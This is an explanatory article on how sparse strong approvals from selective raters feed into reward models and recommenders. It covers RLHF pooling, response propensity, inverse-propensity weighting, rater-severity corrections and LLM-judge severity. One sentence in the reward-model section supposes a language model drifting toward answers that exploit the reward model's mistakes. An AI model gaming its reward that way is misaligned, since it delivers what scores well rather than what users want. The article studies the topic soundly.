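# Learning what selective people value from their rare strong approvals

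## Selective raters and how approval becomes a training signal

Many AI systems and recommendation services learn from people's approval, such as stars for a film or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. Some people give five stars to most of what they see, while a few rarely give them at all. If one person in ten loves almost nothing, does a system trained on everyone's feedback learn what that person loves?

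A *strong approval* is the highest positive response a feedback system offers, such as 5 out of 5, a heart, or a double thumbs-up. A person's *approval rate*, p, is the share of items they see that they strongly approve. A *selective rater* is someone whose approval rate is far below that of most others, whatever the cause. Researchers have seldom studied selective raters directly. Most of the evidence concerns raters in general, and applying it to selective raters usually requires inference.

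### From approval to a trained model

A language model trained only to predict text does not reliably do what its users ask. Developers correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual method still follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used those rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number estimating how good the answer is.

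In practice the reward model is usually a language model too. Developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and attach one that outputs a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, illustrate the data with a question about who the president of South Africa is. One system answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person asking preferred that answer. Training on this comparison pushes the second answer's score up relative to the first. The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

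P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training searches for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

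The score r depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who was choosing. Developers ordinarily train reward models by *pooling*, which means fitting one such model to everyone's feedback without using the raters' identities as input. They can pool single ratings just as easily as pairs, for example by training the model to estimate the probability that a user liked an answer.

Once trained, the reward model replaces the human raters. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because it may otherwise drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model never learned what one person in ten loves, the language model will not learn it in this last stage.

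Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their model pleased people who had provided none of the training data. These new labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did. This is good evidence for pooling people's preferences where they mostly want the same things, but weak evidence about a selective rater, because GPT-3 was easy to beat and a group's preference rate can stay high while the model serves one member badly. They acknowledge this limit, describing the result as alignment to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and researchers, and calling for more study of inputs on which people disagree. The wider concern is now called pluralistic alignment, the aim of building AI systems that serve people with differing values instead of one averaged preference.

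### Predicting a rating from similar people

Recommender systems, by contrast, keep track of who gave each rating. The classic method, *collaborative filtering*, predicts how someone will rate an item from the ratings given by people with similar past ratings. *Trust your neighbors* (Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Eric has not seen *Titanic*. Lucy, whose taste is close to his, rated it 5, and Diane, whose taste is not, rated it 3. Suppose Lucy's similarity to Eric is 0.75 and Diane's is 0.15. Eric's predicted rating is the average of their ratings weighted by similarity, (0.75 × 5 + 0.15 × 3) / (0.75 + 0.15), or about 4.67. Other systems use all the ratings to learn a short list of hidden traits for each person and each item, then predict a rating from how well the two lists match.

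So a recommender doesn't have to average a selective person's ratings with everyone else's, though it does need other people with similar ratings. However, the formula above treats every 5 the same, whoever gave it. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues call this an important flaw, since one user may give the top rating "to only a few outstanding items" while another gives it to most of what they like. The usual fix is to rescale each person's ratings before combining them. Whether that helps depends on why the person gives so few top ratings.

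### Three causes of a low approval rate

One cause is strict use of the scale. *Severity* is how low a person rates compared with others judging the same items, and its opposite is leniency. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) found that severity varied widely among experienced editors at European public broadcasters, who scored a shared set of 30 news articles on four criteria, with 5 as the top score. All the editors had the same written guide, but User 02's average scores ranged from 0.18 to 1.89 across the criteria, while User 19 averaged above 3 on most of them. Not every editor rated every article, so differences in which articles they rated may explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

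Severity alone doesn't show what a person prefers. A strict editor and a lenient one can rank the same articles in the same order, even though the strict editor gives lower scores. Statisticians can therefore treat severity as its own quantity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), for example, estimate it separately from item difficulty in *Rating the Raters*.

Another cause is narrow taste. The person uses the scale much as others do but loves fewer things. Someone who wants terse, technical answers from a chatbot, for example, may give low scores to the friendly explanations that most users enjoy. Those scores accurately reflect the person's taste, so they don't need to be corrected.

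A stricter standard and a different taste can leave the same record of likes. A small economic model in *A Theory of Likes* (Benkert and Schmutzler, 2024) can illustrate this if standards vary from person to person, although Benkert and Schmutzler assume one standard for the whole population. In the model, a product is good (worth 1 to everyone), bad (worth 0 to everyone), or one of two controversial kinds, which are worth 1/2 + i and 1/2 − i, where i is a person's taste and lies between −1/2 and 1/2. A person gives a like whenever the product is worth at least some standard R. Someone with i = 0.3 values the controversial kinds at 0.8 and 0.2, so they like the good product and one controversial kind when R is 0.75, but only the good product when R is 0.9. Someone with i = 0 values both controversial kinds at 0.5, so they like only the good product even when R is 0.75.

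Real data have this problem too. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected participants' scores, from 1 to 100, for chatbot answers. It acknowledges that its data cannot separate the causes of differences between two participants' scores.

The remaining cause, unrelated to standards or taste, is *response propensity*, the chance that a delighted person records their delight. For most people it seems to be very low. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers at Google who were using an internal coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every answer. In about 36,000 turns of conversation, the developers pressed either button about 200 times, or 0.6% of the time. Nam and colleagues attributed this to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work. Interfaces do little to motivate users. *Designing the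 Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a set of usability studies that drew on eBay users and staff, found that requests for feedback often gave no clear sign of how the user would benefit.

Satisfied people may be especially quiet. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of the messages that users wrote to chatbots, which it attributes to people often ending the conversation once they have what they wanted. A person's silence can also mean different things at different points in a conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in a live product, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and click it on the concrete answer that follows.

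*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models recorded approval as a product, Y = Y* × T. Y* is 1 if the user is truly satisfied and 0 if not, and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it and 0 if not. The system records an approval (Y = 1) only when both are 1. A missing approval may come from a dissatisfied user or from a satisfied user who did nothing, and the log is the same in both cases. The paper uses actions such as copying an answer, but the reasoning also applies to hearts and thumbs. Over many items, a person's approval rate p is the share of items that delight them multiplied by their response propensity. Suppose one person is delighted by 30% of answers and records it 2% of the time, while another is delighted by 0.6% of answers and records it every time. Only the second is hard to please, but both have an approval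 rate of 0.6%.

The three causes call for different remedies, and the wrong remedy can do harm. Rescaling the ratings may be enough for a strict rater. It does little for someone with narrow taste, because that person ranks answers differently from other people and rescaling doesn't change the ranking. They need a model that takes into account who is asking. For someone who rarely clicks, the first step is to stop counting silence as dislike. A system that mistakes this person for a strict rater will learn from hundreds of unmarked answers that the person disliked nearly all of them. One person can also have several of these causes at once, which makes them harder to diagnose.

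### Whether selective people judge better

*Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024) argues, roughly, that people who are hard to please have better judgement and that a system should therefore give their ratings more weight. The study used 4.7 million restaurant reviews from Yelp to compare "deflating" raters, whose average rating was below 3.38 stars, with "inflating" raters, whose average was above 4.33. For each group, the researchers ranked 3,146 much-reviewed restaurants by the average rating from 20 of the group's raters per restaurant, then checked how well the ranking recovered the restaurants' overall Yelp scores. Of the restaurants that the deflating raters placed in the top category, 59% belonged there, against 49% for the inflating raters. In the bottom category the figures were 56% and 52%, and in the middle the groups differed little.

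The result is real, but the spread of the ratings can explain it without assuming that deflating raters have better judgement. Inflating raters gave 5 stars to nearly everything, so twenty of their ratings hold little information about which restaurant is better. Deflating raters spread their ratings almost evenly over the five stars, which alone would make their rankings more informative. Many of them therefore gave 5 stars fairly often, so they are not selective raters in the sense used here. The test of good judgement was also agreement with the average of all Yelp users, which a person with unusual taste would tend to fail even if they were discerning.

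In the same data, individual ratings depended more on the rater than on the restaurant. When Stoikov and colleagues predicted these ratings, a one-standard-deviation difference in the rater's average shifted the rating by 0.66 stars, while the same difference in the restaurant's average shifted it by 0.42.

### Ana and the four answers

An invented example shows what happens when a system ignores who gave each rating. Ten people score four chatbot answers, P, Q, R and S, from 1 to 5. Nine of them are generous raters who agree on everything. The tenth, Ana, seldom gives a 5, but she loves R.

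| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine generous raters | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Plain average of all ten | 4.7 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

Ana gives lower scores than the others, with a mean of 2.75 against their 4, and ranks the answers differently. She rated all four answers, so response propensity doesn't affect the result. Without her, the averages would be 5, 4, 4 and 3. Her one strong approval raises R's average by a tenth of a point, which breaks its tie with Q but leaves it well below P.

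A plain average treats Ana's 2 as the same quantity as anyone else's 2. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* notes that picking the model with the highest mean score assumes that scores can be meaningfully added across people. On that assumption, P wins and Ana gets an answer she rates 2.

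## What a rare strong approval reveals, and what silence reveals

A plain average also treats Ana's 5 like anyone else's, even though hers is rarer. Suppose that over a longer record she gives a 5 to one answer in 100, while each generous rater gives a 5 to half of all answers. Information theory measures how unexpected an event is by its *surprisal*, −log₂ p, where p is the event's probability, in this case the rater's approval rate. A generous rater's 5 carries 1 bit, as much as a coin toss, while Ana's carries 6.6 bits, about as much as six or seven heads in a row.

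A system may learn a lot from one of Ana's 5s, but she gives so few that her record as a whole is still less informative than a generous rater's. Anyone who knows her habits expects her to withhold the 5, so each answer without one carries only about 0.014 bits. If we count only whether each answer got a 5, 100 answers yield about 8 bits from Ana and 100 bits from a generous rater.

### When an approval is news about the person's values

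Surprisal depends only on how often an event happens. If Ana pressed the top button at random once in every 100 answers, each press would still carry 6.6 bits, but none of them would be about the answers. The relevant quantity is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the answer reduces uncertainty about whether she will approve. If she presses at random, knowing the answer doesn't help, so the mutual information is zero. If her approval depends only on the answer, all of the roughly 8 bits in her responses to 100 answers are about her taste.

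Real people fall in between, and a little noise distorts rare approvals more than common ones. Suppose Ana loves 1% of answers and approves half of those, but also approves 0.5% of the rest because she is in a good mood or her finger slips. In 10,000 answers, she gives 50 approvals that she means and about 50 that she doesn't. A generous rater who loves half of all answers, and approves at the same rates, gives 2,500 sincere approvals and 25 stray ones. So a system that weighted approvals only by their surprisal would sometimes give the most weight to accidents.

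*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence of how much real approvals depend on the item. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in 2022, was good. They approved of 89.7% of the messages that users had liked and 82.5% of those that users had left unmarked, a difference of only seven points. Dislikes were more informative, since the crowdworkers approved of only 38.4% of the messages that users had flagged as off topic. However, "good" is a low bar and the crowdworkers were strangers to the users, so a like may reveal more about the user's own taste than these figures suggest.

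People also approve things for reasons other than enjoying them. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many deliberately clicked on posts or quickly skipped them to steer what the platform showed next. Earlier research they review describes users who, for the same reason, withhold likes or ignore content they enjoy. A selective rater may therefore be trying to shape their feed rather than show what they enjoy.

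### What silence means

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an unmarked item delighted someone. Let π be the share of items that delight the person and e the person's response propensity, and assume that the person never approves anything else. Then

P(delight given silence) = π(1 − e) / (1 − πe)

Suppose 10% of items delight the person. If they record delight 5% of the time, silence lowers the chance that an item delighted them only from 10% to about 9.5%, which is almost no evidence. If they record it 95% of the time, silence lowers the chance to about 0.6%, and a system can safely assume that an unmarked item didn't delight them.

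For chatbots, 5% is probably closer to the truth, and may be too high. BlenderBot's users gave a thumbs-up to 2.3% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, and 69% of users never pressed either button. The Google developers Nam and colleagues studied used the buttons in only 2% of conversations, in a sample that left out the lightest users.

Written praise is rare too. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1% were positive about the previous answer, 17% were negative, and 82% expressed no opinion. Nam and colleagues found a similar imbalance at Google, where about 7% of messages were negative and 1% were positive. They suggest that complaining often helps users get a better answer, while praise often doesn't. If so, a user's silence may be weak evidence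 that they were content, but not that they were delighted.

Some settings produce far more feedback. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) reports that users rated somewhat less than half of conversations in the 2017 Alexa Prize, a contest between chatbots on Amazon's Echo devices. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a small trial of an AI agent for genetic analysis, in which 11 participants submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations, or 86.5%. Individual rates ranged from 66.7% to 100%. The true rates may be higher, because one submission could cover several conversations. People in a trial know that someone wants their feedback, which probably explains much of the difference from ordinary use.

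Feedback rates for individual users of ordinary chatbots are hard to find, but data from a video platform offer a rough substitute. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, starting from a sample of 27,000 users. Only about 29% of users ever pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" that month. Among those, 60% flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the videos they saw, while about 4% flagged at least 1 in 100. Including those who never flagged anything, nearly nine in ten users flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000. These buttons record dislike rather than approval, and reaching them takes several taps, so the numbers don't carry over to hearts or thumbs-up. But they show that people on one platform can differ more than tenfold in how often they give explicit feedback.

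The people who respond may also be unusual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave Anthropic's Claude, warns that these users chose to give feedback and may be more likely to rate very helpful or very bad conversations.

### Treating every unmarked item as a dislike

The simplest way to train on likes is to label every approved item positive and every other item negative. If a person loves 100 of 1,000 items but approves only 5% of the ones they love, the log contains 5 approvals and 995 blanks. Those blanks include 95 items the person loved, so 95% of the loved items get the wrong label.

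The alternative, called *positive-unlabelled learning*, treats the blanks as a mixture of positives and negatives. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of these methods, compares the problem to medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. If diabetes isn't listed, the patient may not have it, or may have it but never have seen a doctor.

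The simple method does work in one case. If every loved item has the same chance c of receiving a click, then

P(click on item) = c × P(person loves item)

A model trained on clicks then puts the items in the right order but gives probabilities that are too low. Dividing by c corrects them. Bekker and Davis show that the order is also right if people are more likely to click on items that are more clearly positive.

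The order can be wrong when c depends on the item in other ways. Suppose someone loves 60% of technical answers but clicks on only 2% of the ones they love, because they are busy with the work they asked about. They love 20% of jokes and click on 10% of those. The click rates are 1.2% for technical answers and 2% for jokes, so the model learns that this person prefers jokes.

Pooling creates the same error even when each person's c is constant. Imagine that half of users love only terse answers and click on 1% of them, while the other half love only friendly answers and click on 10%. In each user's own log, the style they love has the higher approval rate. In the pooled log, terse answers get an approval rate of 0.5% and friendly ones get 5%, although equally many people love each. A reward model trained on that log would favour friendly answers for everyone, because the people who love terse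 answers click less often.

Peng and colleagues were more cautious in building a reward model from WildChat, and left unclear replies out of the training data instead of labeling them negative. Their larger model scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, compared with 62.8% for the best of the eight conventional reward models they tested. On RewardBench, an older test, their larger model did worse than most of the eight. Useful training data therefore remains after the unclear replies are removed, but all of it comes from people who chose to react.

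### Feedback that is missing not at random

Leaving out blanks is harmless if they are a random sample of all reactions, but often they aren't. Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for the observed ratings.

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked 5,400 users of Yahoo! Music's online radio how often they rated the songs they heard. For songs they loved, 94% answered "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Such self-reports may exaggerate, but a missing rating from these listeners usually meant indifference.

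The researchers then had each listener rate ten songs chosen at random. Ratings of 4 and 5 were many times rarer among these ratings than among those listeners had chosen to enter earlier. Part of the gap arose because the radio played songs to suit each listener, so Marlin and colleagues don't regard the gap alone as conclusive, though they find it compelling together with the survey.

Ignoring the problem can make a bad model look good. In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues showed this with partly simulated film ratings, for which they knew every true value. They compared two sets of predictions with the same number of mistakes. The first predicted 5 stars for some 1-star films, and the second predicted 5 stars for some 4-star films, which is much less serious. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. But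 when they checked only the 5% of ratings that their simulated users revealed, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173. The worse predictions looked far better because the simulated users, like real ones, seldom rated films they hated.

### Correcting for people who seldom respond

Schnabel and colleagues fixed this with *inverse-propensity weighting*, which divides each observed error by the chance of observing it. A rating with a 1 in 20 chance of appearing counts 20 times, to make up for the 19 like it that are missing. In their simulation, this recovered the true errors of 0.102 and 0.026.

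Likes need a different formula, because a blank doesn't show whether the person disliked the item or said nothing. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, derived one:

Loss = (1/N) Σ [ (Y/θ) L₁ + (1 − Y/θ) L₀ ]

The sum runs over N pairs of a person and an item. Y is 1 if the person approved the item and 0 if not, and θ is the response propensity, the chance that a loved item receives a recorded approval. L₁ is the model's error if the person loves the item, and L₀ is its error if the person doesn't. Saito and colleagues interpreted θ as the chance that the person sees the item, but the algebra is the same.

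Each blank counts as one negative. With θ at 5%, each approval counts as 20 positives and *minus* 19 negatives. In the earlier log, the 5 approvals therefore cancel 95 of the 995 negatives, which gives the correct totals of 100 positives and 900 negatives.

That log had exactly the expected number of approvals, though, and real logs vary. Saito and colleagues show that each item adds variance in proportion to

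γ(1/θ − γ)(L₁ − L₀)²

where γ is the chance that the person loves the item. When θ is small, 1/θ is huge and dominates the result. The table applies the formula to someone who loves each of 1,000 items with a chance of 10%.

| Response propensity | Approvals expected | Weight of each approval | Estimated number of loved items (± one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 1.05 | 100 ± 10 |
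| 5% | 5 | 20 | 100 ± 45 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 200 | 100 ± 141 |

At a response propensity of 0.5%, the log has a 61% chance of containing no approvals, which gives an estimate of zero loved items. A single approval gives an estimate of 200. The estimate is correct on average, but no individual log can yield the correct number.

A common remedy is *clipping*, which sets a floor under θ. With a floor of 5%, each approval from the quietest person in the table counts 20 times instead of 200. The estimates vary much less, but on average they recover only a tenth of what the person loves, so clipping understates the tastes of the people who most need the correction. Saito and colleagues tested the clipped version on song ratings from Yahoo, and it beat older methods on almost every ranking measure. But they estimated θ from each song's popularity and used the same value for every listener, so the test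 doesn't show whether the method helps people who seldom respond.

The weights also have to be right. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a literature survey, notes that the method is unbiased only if the propensities are correct, and that finding them remains an open problem in complex settings. A log of likes gives only the approval rate, the product of π and e. Bekker and Davis explain that, without added assumptions, one can't tell from such data whether there are few positives or few responses. Satisfaction surveys make this easier, because the platform can see who ignored the question. In *USM* (2024), Yu, Wen and colleagues at TikTok trained a separate model to predict whether a user would answer, and weighted the answers by the inverse of the predicted probability.

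Some methods avoid propensities by searching the blanks for items that the person almost certainly doesn't love. One of them hides a few approved items, called spies, among the blanks and trains a classifier to separate the remaining approved items from the blanks. It then treats as negatives only the blanks that score lower than every spy. Bekker and Davis warn that this is unreliable with too few spies, and a selective rater with five approvals can supply very few.

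### Data that would separate the causes of a low approval rate

More data of the same kind won't reveal whether someone has a strict standard, narrow taste or a low response propensity. Forced ratings can identify the last of these. If a system asks for ratings on randomly chosen items, as Marlin and colleagues did, the share that gets the top rating estimates π, and dividing the usual approval rate by π gives the response propensity, e. Ten random items would usually be enough to distinguish the two people described earlier who share an approval rate of 0.6%. The one who loves 30% of items but seldom clicks would love none of the ten only 3% of the time, while the one who loves 0.6% and always clicks would love none 94% of the time.

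Repeated items give another estimate of e. If a person approved an item once and meant it, but is silent when it appears again, they probably still like it and just didn't click. Someone who approves only 2 of 100 such items again may have a response propensity near 2%, if familiarity hasn't dulled the pleasure and the button no longer shows the old approval. Repeats also test how much approval depends on mood. In about 1,700 cases, a Yahoo listener had rated the same song both in ordinary use and in the study, and Marlin and colleagues found good agreement between the two ratings.

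On Kuaishou, about 8% of users flagged a video on a repeat showing after letting it pass the first time. They watched these videos for an average of half a second at first and almost 11 seconds on the repeat. Many had probably skipped the video before forming an opinion, so silence about an item that appeared on someone's screen can still mean that the person barely looked at it.

Neither test distinguishes a strict standard from narrow taste, because a strict person and a person with narrow taste may both honestly love very little. Telling them apart requires other people's ratings of the same items. If Ana is merely strict, her few 5s should go to the answers that others rate highest. In the example with four answers, she gave her 5 to R, which everyone else placed below P, so her taste seems to differ. One approval is weak evidence, and collecting more could take a long time with likes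 alone. Ratings on the full scale help sooner, because the order of a strict person's 2s, 3s and 4s can also be compared with other people's.

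## Correcting for how strictly each person rates

Once a system has reason to think someone is strict, it can adjust their scores before using them. The simplest adjustments need only the person's own ratings. Stronger adjustments use everyone's ratings to jointly estimate how strict each person is and how good each item is.

### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

*Mean-centring* subtracts a person's average rating from each of their ratings:

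centred rating = rating − person's mean

A positive centred rating means the person liked the item more than they like most items they rate. In the film example from Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, Diane gave *Titanic* 3 stars, but her average is 3.75, so her centred rating is −0.75. Lucy's 5 becomes +1.4 because her average is 3.6. Averaging these two numbers, weighted by each person's similarity to Eric, and adding the result to his average of 3.5 gives a predicted rating of 4.54, slightly below the 4.67 predicted from the raw ratings.

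*Standardising* goes one step further and divides by the person's standard deviation, which measures how widely their ratings spread around their mean:

standardised rating = (rating − person's mean) / person's standard deviation

Two people can both average 3 stars even if one alternates between 1 and 5 and the other gives almost everything a 3. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues argue that a 5 from the second person is more exceptional and so reflects greater appreciation. Mean-centring turns both 5s into +2, but standardising gives the second person's 5 a higher score.

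The table applies both corrections to Ana and the nine generous raters.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.7 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Average after mean-centring | 0.825 | −0.075 | 0.225 | −0.975 |
| Average after standardising | 1.215 | −0.058 | 0.173 | −1.331 |

Centring and standardising change the units of each person's scores, but P still wins because nine of the ten people prefer it. When everyone has rated the same items, centring can't change the order, because it lowers every item's average by the same amount (3.875 here). Standardising can change the order, but here it shrinks Ana's preference for R relative to the others' preference for P. This is because it divides each person's scores by their spread, and hers is wider (a standard deviation of 1.30 against 0.71). R would win on the plain and centred averages if at least three of the ten people had Ana's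 ratings, and after standardising if at least four did.

Centring matters more when people rate different items. Suppose a strict editor who averages 2 gives one article a 3, and a lenient editor who averages 4.5 gives another a 4. The second article has the higher raw score, but the first has the higher centred score (+1 versus −0.5).

### What the corrections do to a heart or a thumbs-up

Many systems record only whether a person approved. If an approval counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the ratings of someone with approval rate p have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)).

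Centring turns an approval into 1 − p and a missing approval into −p. The gap between them is (1 − p) − (−p) = 1, whatever p is. So centring gives a rare approval no extra weight relative to the same person's silence. Standardising divides that gap by the standard deviation, which makes it

1 / √(p(1 − p))

A more drastic option is to give each person the same budget to split equally among their approvals. Someone who approves a fraction p of the N items they see then gives each approval 1/(pN) of the budget.

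| Approval rate | Gap after centring | Gap after standardising | Weight of one approval under an equal budget (50% approver = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 32 | 500 |

An approval from someone who approves 1% of items can count the same as one from someone who approves 50%, five times as much, or 50 times as much, depending on the method. We can't tell from the approvals alone which method is right. Standardising is correct if everyone's enjoyment varies by the same amount from item to item, and an equal budget is correct if everyone's approvals add up to the same total enjoyment. Both are assumptions about how strongly people feel, and choosing between them partly means deciding whose approvals should count for more.

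Large weights magnify accidental approvals as well as sincere ones. The system also has to estimate p from the same sparse record. Someone with a true approval rate of 1% has a 37% chance of approving nothing in 100 items. Their standard deviation is then zero, so their standardised score is undefined. They also have an 18% chance of approving exactly two items, which would make the gap 7 instead of 10. *User Bias Removal in Review Score Prediction* (Wadbude, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) standardised the scores of Amazon reviewers and met the same problem with people who gave every product the same score, so it set their standardised scores to zero.

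### Evidence from peer review

Academic conferences have long faced this problem, because each reviewer scores only a few papers. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) gives the example of a paper that gets 8 out of 10 from a lenient reviewer and 2 from a strict one. In a simulation from *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022), each reviewer scored only three papers, but standardising each reviewer's three scores still reduced the error considerably.

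That simulation assigned papers at random and assumed that every reviewer's score was a straight-line function of a paper's true quality. Real reviewers' scores are less regular. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, who chaired the programme of a large machine learning conference in 2012 and found reviewer normalisation "significantly harmful". They point to small samples and to scales that differ irregularly. For example, one reviewer's 0.2 might mean the same as another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the other's 0.9, so no single shift or stretch can line up their scales.

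One response is to keep only each person's ranking, but Wang and Shah prove that this discards useful information, even if nobody knows how each reviewer uses the scale. Suppose two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Rankings can't help, since neither reviewer scored both papers. Always choosing the higher-scored paper isn't safe either, because one reviewer may always score higher than the other. But a partly random rule beats a coin toss for every possible pair of scales. It chooses the higher-scored paper with a probability that starts at 50% and rises with the gap between the scores. This works even when one reviewer always scores higher, because the gap is larger when that reviewer has the better paper. The advantage can be tiny, though, and the proof depends on random assignment, which is missing when people pick their own films or write their own prompts.

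### Estimating strictness and quality together

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model for analysing tests in 1960. It estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Applied to approvals, it becomes

log [P(approve) / P(not approve)] = θ − ρ

where θ is the item's quality and ρ is the rater's severity. Suppose an item has θ = 0. A rater with ρ = 0 approves it 50% of the time, and a much stricter rater with ρ = 4.6 approves it 1% of the time. If the item's quality rises to θ = 2, the chances become 88% and about 7%. The strict rater still approves far less often, but the odds of approval have risen by the same factor for both people.

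The *many-facet Rasch model* extends this to scales with several points and forms with several criteria. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) used it to compare people and language models as raters of summaries:

log [P(score of c + 1) / P(score of c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here δ is how hard it is to score well on a criterion, such as coherence, and τ_c is how hard it is to move from score c to the next one. Fitting all the terms together avoids penalising an article for getting strict editors, or making an editor look strict merely for getting bad articles.

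Correcting for strictness only works if raters rate some of the same things. If the strict editors read one set of articles and the lenient editors read another, you can't calculate whether low ratings come from strict editors or bad articles. A few shared articles, or a chain of editors who each share some articles with the next, are enough to put everyone on one scale.

When every rater has scored every item, an item's estimated quality in a Rasch model depends only on its total score, so a selective rater's points count the same as anyone else's. In Ana's example the totals are 47 for P, 41 for R, 38 for Q and 29 for S, so the model ranks the answers in the same order as the plain average does.

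It also assumes that everyone would rank the items in the same order, apart from chance, so Ana's 5 for R appears to be an unlikely accident. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the items, not as a reason to change the model. An analyst who follows that advice would look into why Ana's 5 fits so badly, but a system that keeps only the quality estimates would lose that information.

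Some newer statistical models relax these assumptions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the usual models give each rater the same severity for everything they rate, which may be unrealistic. Sachdeva and Boudol let severity vary by subject in their study of how nine language models rated hateful comments. In 82 of the 126 combinations of language model and targeted group they tested, the language model was significantly stricter or more lenient than usual. When people rate matters of taste, severity that varies by subject reflects what they prefer. If Ana is strict about friendly explanations and lenient about terse ones, that difference is her preference for terse explanations.

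### Dawid and Skene's error rates

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a related method for sorting things into categories, as doctors do when they make a diagnosis. It assumes that each case has one true category, and it gives each rater a table of error rates:

P(rater reports category l, given that the true category is j)

The calculation starts with a guess at each item's true category, such as the majority answer. It uses that guess to estimate each rater's error rates, then uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

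Unlike the Rasch model, this approach can give a rare approval more weight. Suppose half of all answers are good. Ana approves 5% of the good ones and 0.1% of the bad ones, while a generous rater approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. An approval from Ana raises the chance that an answer is good from 50% to 98%, compared with 75% for an approval from the generous rater.

However, the method can only find such error rates for Ana if her approvals tend to agree with other people's. If she loves answers like R and the nine others prefer answers like P, the calculation will normally settle on the majority's view of what is good, treat Ana's approvals as errors, and give them less weight. That makes sense for a diagnosis, where a lone dissenter is usually wrong, but much less sense for someone who likes terse answers.

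### The severity of AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to rate text, and these models also differ in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above it (Llama 3.3 70B). Yet every model's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure how high or low a rater scores overall, so a developer who chose a model by correlation alone wouldn't notice these differences in severity.

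Trained people differed far less than the models in how strictly they rated. On four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, the two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages of the 11 models tested differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven raters will spread out more than two, but even after allowing for that, the models varied 8 to 15 times as much.

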